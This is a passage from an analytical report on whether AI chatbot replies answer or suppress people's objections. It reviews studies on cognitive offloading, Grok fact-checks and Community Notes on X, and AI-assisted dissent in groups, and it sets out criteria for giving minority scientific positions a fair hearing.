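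Both findings can be right, because it is easier to recognise a true statement than to explain a topic in your own words. Critical engagement needs a skill closer to explaining. Someone could score well on Luettgau and colleagues' test without being able to restate an objection or find the best answer to it. But advice about vegetable gardens doesn't test critical engagement very well either.

Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support as a claim about effort. People who get a ready answer often do less of their own thinking, particularly when nothing rewards them for doing more. There is only indirect evidence that they examine other people's objections less.

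### If the AI is usually right

Even if both premises are true, someone could reply that people should think less when they have access to something that thinks better. Few people complain that drivers with satellite navigation no longer study maps, and users can spend the time they save on one objection considering another. This reply is close to the preemptionist view, which Lange rejects, that a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons.

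Shaw and Nave's results support this argument more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right. From the accuracy figures in the first experiment, access to it improves average accuracy when

*71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8*

which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.36. So people who often followed the assistant blindly would still have done better on average than people without one, even if it had been wrong on six puzzles out of ten. This assumes that they would consult and follow it just as readily as they did in the experiment. Today's chatbots are right far more often than that on most questions with a clear answer.

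The argument also weakens part of the evidence from the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their model would get wrong, and they found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If people do, much of the drop in "I don't know" answers would be an improvement.

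But an informed colleague's specific objection is a sign that the chatbot may be wrong on this question, despite its high average accuracy. A chatbot that answers 95% of teachers' questions correctly could be right much less often on the questions where a knowledgeable person disagrees with it.

### Errors that everyone shares

The argument from efficiency is also about individual users. Imagine fifteen teachers at a school who each judge an objection correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. An AI judges it correctly 95% of the time. Each teacher who defers to the AI is wrong 5% of the time instead of 20%, so all fifteen have a good reason to defer.

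The result is different for the staff as a whole, because when the AI is wrong, all fifteen teachers are wrong together and nobody is left to point out the mistake. If they had thought for themselves, a majority would have been wrong only about 0.4% of the time, and at least one teacher would almost always have been right. Those who were right could correct the others in a staff meeting, as long as the teachers talked to each other and listened.

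These figures exaggerate the contrast. Teachers train at similar colleges and read the same books, so their mistakes are not independent. AI users don't all share the same errors either, since Grok and Perplexity agreed on only about half of the posts that Renault and colleagues checked. But users of the same chatbot will share many errors, and switching to another may not add much variety. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that nearly all produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to produce a wider range. The study measured variety rather than accuracy, so some of the missing claims may have been false.

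### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Deferring to a good source is safe only if people would notice when it stopped being good. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment seem not to have noticed, since those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident at the end than those who got fewer. Rewards and feedback together made people better at rejecting wrong answers, but disputes about research rarely involve either.

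People may also lose the skills they would need to think for themselves. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who were used to AI assistance performed worse without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It says that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had caused no similar loss, because they left the reasoning to the student.

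*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes a similar problem in software teams. To deliver faster, a team may sensibly accept AI-written code that nobody fully understands, but each such decision adds to a "cognitive debt" that is hard to see. The team thinks it understands the system better than it does, and may discover this only when something breaks.

A convincing answer doesn't inevitably end the user's own thinking. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, which generally found that students who used language models learned more and improved in higher-order reasoning. In one of them, the benefits for students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile. The effect probably depends a lot on whether a teacher or the task makes students do some of the work.

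Thinking less about an answer is easiest to justify when mistakes soon become obvious. A driver quickly finds out that a route was wrong, and a bad spreadsheet formula usually produces a strange number. But a teacher who dismisses a sound objection to homework may keep assigning it for another twenty years without any sign that she was wrong, and her colleagues are less likely to correct her if they ask the same chatbot.

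## What AI replies do to discussion between people

Premise 5 of the worry is that individual losses add up in public discussion and in science. Discussion could instead repair these losses, because someone else may raise an objection that one person drops. The teacher's colleague, for example, might bring up the homework research again at a staff meeting. But discussion could also add to the losses if AI replies discourage people from raising objections or make it easier for a group to dismiss them.

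Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and are open to changing their minds. It is meant to bring out what each person knows and expose weak arguments before anyone acts on them, which only works if somebody is willing to disagree.

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed that a few dissenters can influence a majority even when they are plainly wrong. Groups of six judged the colour of blue slides, and two members secretly working for the researchers kept calling them green. The other four said "green" about 8% of the time, while people in groups without the two dissenters almost never did. Moscovici later argued that people who face a majority compare themselves with the others and often go along in public while still disagreeing in private. He thought a persistent minority was more likely to make them look again at the question.

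Charlan Nemeth, another psychologist, found that this second look can be useful even when the minority is wrong. In an experiment she ran with Joel Wachtler, people searched for a simple shape hidden in complicated drawings. Those who heard a minority pick unusual drawings found correct ones that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the minority's picks were right. Those who heard a majority make the same picks mostly copied them.

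So far, this report has counted only the loss of sound challenges as suppression. If Nemeth is right, a group can also lose something when a mistaken objection goes unvoiced. Suppose a chatbot correctly persuades a teacher that her doubts about a new reading scheme are unfounded. She is now better informed, but she won't raise the doubt at the staff meeting, where it might have led somebody to check how the scheme works for weak readers. This argument has limits, since Nemeth's experiment used a short puzzle and meetings don't have time to discuss every mistaken objection.

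### Preparing for an argument with a chatbot

Many people rehearse a disagreement before they have it, and a chatbot is a convenient way to do that. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students spent about five minutes discussing with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Depending on the group, the chatbot always opposed the student, always agreed, or gave one argument for each side. The students then discussed the same question by text chat with a research assistant, who followed a script and disagreed with them for about ten minutes while gradually working towards a consensus.

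| Chatbot | Students who changed their answer | Replies to the person showing agreement | Replies showing disagreement | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 59% | 31% | 14% | 4.56 |
| Balanced | 31% | 39% | 11% | 5.49 |
| Reinforcing | 33% | 49% | 12% | 5.17 |

Song and colleagues compared students' answers before and after the chatbot, so any change of opinion came before the person had said anything. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. A third of the students whose chatbot had agreed with them throughout also changed their answer, so many of them probably had no firm view to begin with. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and it would not have remained so after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to the results on tone.

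The results on tone are more surprising. After a chatbot had told students five times that they were right, they expressed more agreement with a person who contradicted them. Song and colleagues suggest that the students had picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner, which could make discussions more harmonious. But "you make a good point" can also be a polite way to avoid discussing the point, and nobody measured whether the students had considered the person's arguments. The analysis also treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from only 83 people, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

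When students who had faced the opposing chatbot praised the person they talked to, they mostly mentioned the quality of the reasoning. The other groups more often mentioned friendliness. These few dozen written comments are weak evidence that arguing with a chatbot can prepare people to listen to reasons. Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, so they might not choose it for themselves, but they trusted the balanced one at least as much as the one that agreed with them.

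The experiment used GPT-3.5 and one topic that few people feel strongly about. It required every discussion to end in agreement, so it couldn't show whether some chatbots leave people less willing to agree. It also had no group that prepared without a chatbot.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) did include people who worked alone. The researchers asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own side on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite position, while 58 wrote an essay instead.

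People who argued for their own side against a chatbot that made the opposing case shifted their opinions further towards the other side than people who wrote an essay for their own side (by 0.43 standard deviations). They also reported understanding the other side's perspective much better (by 0.74). This result supports using AI to challenge people's views.

The people who argued against their own side were in a position closer to the teacher's. They challenged their own belief, and the chatbot defended it. Afterwards, they reported understanding the other side 0.53 standard deviations less well than people who had written an essay making the same case alone. Building an objection without an instant rebuttal may have helped the essay writers see its point. However, the 58 essay writers were split between two tasks, so each comparison rests on very few of them.

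Two weeks later, those who had argued against their own side with the chatbot scored slightly higher on a general measure of perspective-taking. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the comparison included only ten essay writers. A cooperative chatbot also worked better than a combative one for people arguing against their own side. In the combative debates, offering a small bonus for good performance increased participants' self-reported critical reflection by 0.70 standard deviations. In the puzzle experiments, rewards combined with feedback had made people better at rejecting an AI's wrong answers, so part of the problem may be that people usually have little reason to make the effort.

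### Asking Grok in the middle of a dispute

On X, the AI replies publicly within the dispute. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025, 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite a September 2026 revision of the study, which used 188 posts and found that Grok 3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and they matched one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure, asking Grok is a bit like asking one more fact-checker. Its verdict is worth considering,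 but someone who posts it in a thread as the last word gives it more weight than they would give a single professional's opinion.

Grok has been less dependable on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the wider war that began in February 2026, Grok sometimes missed fakes and sometimes cited human fact-checkers. If people who might have checked claims themselves leave it to Grok, Grok will have less human fact-checking to draw on.

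In the survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional ones did. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to the AI fact-checks when the researchers named Grok as the source, but not when they named Perplexity. An AI can't settle a dispute between two groups if one of them distrusts it, though that distrust may also allow some challenges to continue.

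A user who tags Grok is usually expressing doubt about somebody else's post. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts and rated 51.4% of them true, so about half of these verdicts contradicted the doubter. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts, so most doubts about the posts Grok rated true were probably unsound.

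Answering an unsound doubt is not suppression, and few other sources do it. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, so only 8% of their verdicts rate a claim true. Grok may often be the only source that answers people who wrongly doubt accurate information.

But Grok gave users little evidence to examine. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. So the worry about well-sourced replies doesn't apply to most of Grok's answers in these threads. Speed is still a concern, since half of the answers arrived within 59 seconds. Users who accept an answer without a named source or link are relying much more on Grok's reputation than on evidence in the reply.

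Few other people see these exchanges. In the 2025 data that Bobek and colleagues collected, the median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The lack of replies doesn't show that Grok ended the discussion, because most human comments deep in a thread may go unanswered too, and the study didn't compare the two. Some of the requests weren't attempts to find anything out. Wack and Warren's coding model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and the researchers found in their own checks that some people tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post.

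### Community Notes after Grok

X also has a correction system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes visible only when people who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. Publication therefore depends on persuading people who often disagree with you, though the process is not quite a conversation.

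Community Notes on X are slow and cover few of the posts that users ask Grok about. In Wack and Warren's data, users asked Grok about 29,294 top-level posts that were still online months later. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of these posts, and 3.3% had a visible note. The median visible note was written or displayed hours after users first asked Grok, which usually answered within about a minute. X also never shows notes that confirm a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of these on the same posts.

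Still, the volunteers caught some things that a true-or-false verdict would leave out. Visible notes appeared on 1.6% of the posts that Grok had judged true. Of these notes, 37.4% addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details rather than disputing the main claim. Like the reply about homework, these posts may have been accurate but incomplete. There were only about 60 such notes, so the result is suggestive and doesn't establish how often Grok overlooks context.

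If Grok's quick answers draw people away from the slower process of Community Notes, X could lose a place where users have to convince their opponents. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that projection. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suggested that people may be using AI as a substitute, but they said their data didn't show that Grok caused the drop.

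Fatigue among the volunteers is another possible cause. Indicator reported signs of it in October 2025, and about 90% of their notes never appear, which must be discouraging. A projection from three months of data can't separate fatigue from the effect of Grok if both set in at about the same time. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok requests were neither more nor less likely to receive note requests or visible notes later. This counts against the idea that volunteers skip a post because Grok has already dealt with it, but people who get used to asking Grok might still stop writing notes altogether.

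X has let people automate the writing of Community Notes since July 2025. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The number of visible notes could therefore stay steady while fewer people write them. Human raters still have to agree before a note appears, so AI authors may only be doing the tedious part. But writing a note requires working out what is wrong with a post and finding evidence for it, while a rater can approve the note in a few seconds.

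The rating step doesn't always stop bad notes from spreading, either. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that misdated a news clip of a Boston protest to 2017. The system never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

### Less hostility, and perhaps less argument

*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people had written themselves with 50 that involved Grok. All of them responded to false claims on subjects such as vaccines, elections and climate change. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections had.

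Nobody assigned people to use Grok, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A Grok correction could be as mild as asking whether a claim was true, which gives an angry reader less to attack than flatly saying the poster is wrong. The study counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so it would have missed insults aimed at Grok. The sample also left out corrections that got no reply, and Bobek and colleagues' figures suggest that most of what Grok writes gets none. Even so, a gap of 72 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

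Less hostility could lead to more argument. Someone who keeps quiet for fear of abuse may be willing to tag Grok, which adds a challenge the thread would otherwise lack. Less hostility could also mean that people are arguing less. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they knew they were talking to an AI, and a poster who reads Grok's correction may likewise not dispute it.

Caramancion didn't count replies that disagreed with a correction on its merits, so the study doesn't show which of these possibilities occurred. Both could happen at once. As an invented example, suppose 100 people doubt a post. Without Grok, 10 of them say so, and 5 get a reply from another person that deals with their point. With Grok, 30 of them ask it about the post, and 3 get such a reply from another person. Three times as many doubts would then appear in public, but fewer people would discuss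 them with one another.

Debates can still be hostile when people use AI. For *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans to argue in a small online forum about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better player, with ChatGPT as their only outside source. Participants asked ChatGPT for aggressive replies. Their posts often resembled one another, and some contained straw men, hasty generalizations and personal attacks. Football fans also argue this way without AI, and the study had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of this was due to the AI.

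The similarity between posts matters most for deliberation. If both sides get their arguments from the same system, a thread can grow without anyone adding anything new, and a point that the system tends to leave out may never come up.

Halfway through each session, a third fan joined the debate. Participants then used ChatGPT less, and Zeng and colleagues report that participants did this to communicate better with one another. The researchers also stopped making people take turns at this point, so participants no longer had to wait for each other's posts and may have had less time to consult ChatGPT. If Zeng and colleagues are right about the reason, though, people can notice when an AI is getting in the way of a conversation and put it aside.

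Premise 5 is possible but unproven for public discussion. People now ask an AI about disputed posts on a huge scale, and participation in Community Notes fell after Grok arrived. But no study has compared how many sound objections people raise and answer with and without AI, and a good share of Grok's replies correct mistaken doubts.

### One dissenter in a small group

In a meeting, everyone can see who disagrees, and a junior member may have good reason to keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of four, with three members randomly chosen as seniors and one as a junior. The groups discussed workplace decisions in a chat, such as whom to promote to team leader, under one of these arrangements:

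- There was no AI.
- After every eight messages, an AI questioned the view that the majority was settling on.
- The AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

The last arrangement was meant to protect juniors completely by hiding from seniors which of the AI's messages came from a person. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied than under the other arrangements. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, explain that seniors discounted the AI's messages because they didn't come from a human. The juniors then watched the group ignore their ideas and couldn't claim them.

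The simpler arrangement, in which the AI only raised its own counterarguments, worked better. Juniors were no longer the only source of disagreement in the chat, and they felt less marginalized, more satisfied and no less safe.

However, they had no more influence on the outcome. Across all the arrangements, the group's decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases. This shows that a dissenter can feel better treated without the group taking up the challenge, which an organisation could miss if it judged such a tool by how satisfied people were. Three people outvoting one isn't in itself a failure of deliberation, and because the researchers assigned roles at random, there is no reason to think the juniors were usually right.

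The seniors' reaction also conflicts with the idea that people give AI too much credit. The AI's supposed neutrality didn't help when it opposed three people who had power and already agreed with each other. In the teacher's case, the AI supported the person using it. The same staff could easily accept a chatbot's defence of their homework policy but dismiss its criticism as machine output, though no experiment here tested both reactions in the same group.

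An AI that raises objections on schedule is a version of the devil's advocate, someone a group appoints to argue the other side. Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing that role. Automatic counterarguments may have the same weakness, because groups can tell that nobody holds the view and so nobody will be upset if they drop it.

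A group of AIs can also act as a majority that people feel pressure to agree with. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same obviously wrong answer, and on average they went along with it 37% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) looked for similar pressure from panels of AIs. Its 348 participants predicted, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

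People did better with three AIs than with one, but five were no better than three. When the AIs all agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, much as a single ally had in Asch's experiments. When the AIs disagreed widely, people became confused and used the advice less well. Giving the AIs a more human style did not increase conformity on average.

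How far someone should trust a unanimous panel depends on whether its members make their mistakes independently. For a question with two equally likely answers, if three AIs are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right when they all agree is

*p³ ÷ [p³ + (1 − p)³]*

Suppose three AIs each answer a question with two options and are right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 70%. Tsuchiya and Baba drew their AIs from a single family of models trained on the same 500 cases, and participants could not tell how much the errors overlapped.

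Someone who puts an objection to three chatbots is in the same position. If all three defended the teacher's homework policy, she could count that as three opinions against her colleague's one, even though the chatbots may have been trained on much the same text and would all have been given the question in her words.

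## What a fair hearing for a minority scientific position requires

Most people will never hear directly from a scientist who disagrees with nearly everyone in her field. They learn about her view from a textbook, a news article or an AI reply, which often presents it from the majority's side. Whether an AI reply answers her challenge or suppresses it depends partly on how fairly it presents her view.

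A minority scientific position is a view that few qualified researchers in a field hold and that they support with evidence by the field's standards. A reply gives such a view a fair hearing if it meets five requirements, each of which an outsider can check:

| The reply... | How to check |
|---|---|
| states the position as its holders would | Ask some of them whether they accept the wording |
| gives their best evidence | Compare it with the evidence they rely on most |
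| gives the main reply to that evidence | Look at what their critics have published |
| gives any answer the holders have to that reply | Look at their later work |
| reports the level of support accurately | Look for surveys of the field and recent reviews |

Suppose 95% of specialists think a joint disease starts in the cartilage and 5% think it starts in the bone. A patient asks a chatbot about the cause and gets twenty sentences, five of them about the bone theory. Those five cover what its supporters claim, the scans in which bone changes came first, the usual objection that those patients had old injuries, the supporters' answer that uninjured patients show the same pattern, and how few specialists agree (one in twenty). The chatbot then concludes that the cartilage theory is probably right. This is a fair hearing, even though the bone theory got a quarter of the space with only 5%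 support and the chatbot concluded against it.

"Most experts reject the fringe theory that the disease starts in the bone" is accurate about how much support the theory has but fails the other four requirements. "Experts are divided between cartilage and bone" might please the minority but badly fails the last requirement.

Some organisations already separate hearing an objection from accepting it. Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, quotes the rule that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set for their committees. If part of a committee keeps opposing a proposal, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it doesn't have to succeed. Expert committees can also let dissenters write their own section. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* describes proposals for published minority reports, one of them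 modelled on the dissenting opinions of US Supreme Court judges. This meets the first requirement, because dissenters state their position in their own words.

The level of support for a position depends on whom you count, as Flater shows for votes. If 60 of 100 specialists have no opinion, 35 favour the cartilage theory and five favour the bone theory, then the bone theory is supported by 5% of all specialists but 12.5% of those with an opinion.

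Counting supporters can also make the evidence for a view look stronger than it is. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives an example in which people take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, enough to cancel out your draw. The second and third may have said "red" only because the first did. You say "red" too, and so does everyone after you, even if the group drew mostly blue. Similarly, a hundred specialists who agree may have reached a hundred separate judgements or only a handful. A good report of a view's support therefore includes how many of the supporters have studied the question themselves, if known.

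### Why hear a view that is probably wrong

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for hearing unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true, or it may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the accepted opinion forget the reasons for it and come to hold it as a prejudice.

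Mill also thought you had to hear an opponent's arguments "from persons who actually believe them", not just from your own teachers. A third party's summary can't meet that requirement, so a summary that the believers would accept is a compromise. Mill's argument also gives little guidance on how to divide limited attention, since it applies to a crank's theory as well as a careful minority's.

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field can benefit when some scientists work on a theory that all of them think is less likely to be true than its rival. Say eight laboratories are working on the leading theory of a disease and two more are free to join. Adding them to the leading theory might raise the chance of a cure by two percentage points, while putting them on the other theory might raise it by eight. Kitcher suggested that the wish to be first draws some scientists to unpopular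 theories, where they have fewer competitors. His argument gives some researchers a reason to work on a minority position, though not to believe it, but few will take up an idea they have only met as a caricature.

Helen Longino, another philosopher, treats criticism as part of what makes science objective. Individual scientists can't see all their own assumptions, so they need people with different assumptions to point them out. In *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book of the same name, Furman mentions biologists who described the human egg as a passive recipient of sperm and overlooked its chemical activity. The description seemed right to them, and they probably weren't consciously sexist.

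Longino's conditions include "uptake", which means people must respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it. The third and fourth requirements of a fair hearing apply uptake to both sides. The majority has to answer the minority's evidence, and the minority has to answer back or admit that it can't.

### How a field can settle too early

Mill, Kitcher and Longino do not say how often a field of sensible people would drop a good idea. Zollman examined one way it could happen in a 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

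Four medical researchers know exactly how well an old treatment works. A new one may be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, and using the new one is the only way to get information about it. At the start, researcher A puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, B at 49%, C at 51% and D at 66%, so C and D try it.

The new treatment really is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The researchers share their results, and each of them updates by the same rule:

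*odds afterwards = odds before × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)*

D began with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Multiplying by 4/9 gives 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.

| Researcher | Chance that the new treatment is better, before | After both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Everyone is now below 50%, so they all use the old treatment. Nobody will produce any more evidence about the new one, so the group will never return to it. Nobody reasoned badly, and the chance of two such unlucky results was 16%. If D had seen only her own result, she would have been at 56% and would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

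Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups arranged in a ring, where people saw only their two neighbours' results, took longer to agree than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results, but were more likely to agree on the better treatment.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less mostly disappears. Zollman had set the old option to succeed 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each making 1,000 attempts per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points once the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better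 option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Sharing less helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and options that are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, but they doubt that the effect is common in real science. They also think other remedies are better than ignoring good data. Some researchers could stubbornly keep testing an unpopular option, or a field could set a rule for how much evidence it needs before dropping one.

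A fair hearing is closer to these remedies than to secrecy, but it keeps an option under study only if someone is willing to try it. In the small example, people would learn that the case against the new treatment consists of two weak results, and a real researcher might run a third trial. The researchers in the model wouldn't, because they always use whatever currently looks best.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) points out that the mechanisms that preserve a variety of approaches can also stop a field from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Zollman's more recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, finds that variety helps with hard problems across many models. This also fits several laboratory experiments, in which groups sometimes did better at difficult searches when members saw less of each other's work.

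### When a hearing misleads

The most familiar danger is false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that about half of a sample of articles on global warming in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Science-Based Medicine's *Why antivaxxers reject the concept of scientific consensus as a manufactured construct* warns scientists against debating science deniers at all, because sharing a stage suggests that there is a real scientific dispute. Putting both views in one paragraph of an AI reply could give the same impression, though the paragraph can also state how well supported each view is.

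People can also create doubt on purpose, as tobacco companies did by funding and publicising research that questioned the harms of smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) extends the Bala and Goyal model with a propagandist who passes a biased sample of the evidence to policymakers and the public.

Like the reply about the herbal supplement, such a sample can mislead people even if every study in it is real. Imagine a minister who is 50% sure that a product is harmful. There are ten studies of the question, each as informative as a trial in the four-researcher example. Six point towards harm and four point away from it. If she sees all ten, she ends up 69% sure, but if she sees only the four reassuring ones, she ends up 16% sure.

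Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, try to say when dissent damages science itself. They propose that it does so when four conditions all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards in the field.
- It protects producers from risk at the public's expense.
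- The producers and the public at risk are largely different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is suspected of being harmful because it resembles oestrogen. Toxicologists have an explicit standard against choosing animals that way.

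The damage to science occurs when researchers spend their time answering objections they have already answered, and when some become afraid to state their conclusions plainly. Biddle and Leuschner describe what happened to Michael Mann and his colleagues after they published the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. Two critics without a background in climate science attacked it in papers that, according to Biddle and Leuschner, used the wrong data and then discarded the warming pattern as noise. A congressman demanded Mann's funding records and computer code, and Mann had to get legal advice. The evidence for fear is weaker, and includes a few scientists' remarks and a tendency for official climate reports to underestimate climate change, which could have other causes.

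Under this account, dissent isn't wrong just because money or ambition motivates it. Kitcher had argued that mixed motives can help science by spreading people across more ideas. The account also doesn't cover all bad research. Someone who published a sloppy attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity would do little harm, because no powerful group would use it to harass physicists.

### Whether anyone can sort good dissent from bad

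In *The Fight Against Doubt*, which Furman reviewed, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that no proposed test reliably separates harmful from useful dissent. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, are not protecting producers, since drug companies make money from the treatments and the vaccines. Climate denial suits oil companies but hurts companies that sell alternative energy.

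These cases don't refute the account, because Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that dissent meeting their conditions is harmful, which leaves room for other harmful dissent. But a test that misses AIDS denial isn't much use for sorting harmful dissent from the rest. The objection to the second condition is more serious. The two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, for example when one sees a signal in the data and the other sees noise, which was the disagreement over the hockey stick.

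Simpler tests, such as excluding scientists with a financial stake, do worse. Furman notes that this test would also exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry.

Miller tries to repair the account by treating dissent as inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, if it spreads the risks of error unfairly, or if its standard of evidence is outside a workable range. The last condition rules out some clear abuses. In one experiment on genetically modified corn, nearly all the ladybugs that ate it had died after eight days, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven. But the fairness condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. AIDS denialists said that the drugs caused the disease, so they thought that treating patients was the unfair risk. In such cases,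 Miller would side with whoever's view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That may be good advice for a health minister, but it requires judging the dispute before deciding who deserves a hearing.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* instead attributes the harm to the combination of skewed research and effective publicity. De Melo-Martín and Intemann put more weight on trust. They think a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust scientists, but that dissent becomes dangerous when they don't. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to the denialists, and about 330,000 avoidable deaths followed. An earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy "both misguided and dangerous".

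The five requirements avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on motives or on who profits. Somebody still has to judge whether a view meets the field's standards of evidence, which brings back the problem of separating signal from noise. But a mistake there does less harm than it would if the alternative were silence, because a reader who gets a fair account of a bad theory also learns the main objection to it and that hardly anyone in the field believes it. If a good theory is left out, a reader who has never heard of it can't notice the omission.

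A company that wants to delay regulation may be satisfied if every AI reply merely mentions its doubts, and readers may remember the doubts and forget the numbers. Saying who paid for a study can help when the results differ sharply by funder, as they do for bisphenol A.

### Three disputes judged by what people knew

A useful definition of a fair hearing should also work for people who don't yet know how a dispute will end, since it is easy to say who deserved a hearing once the dispute is settled.

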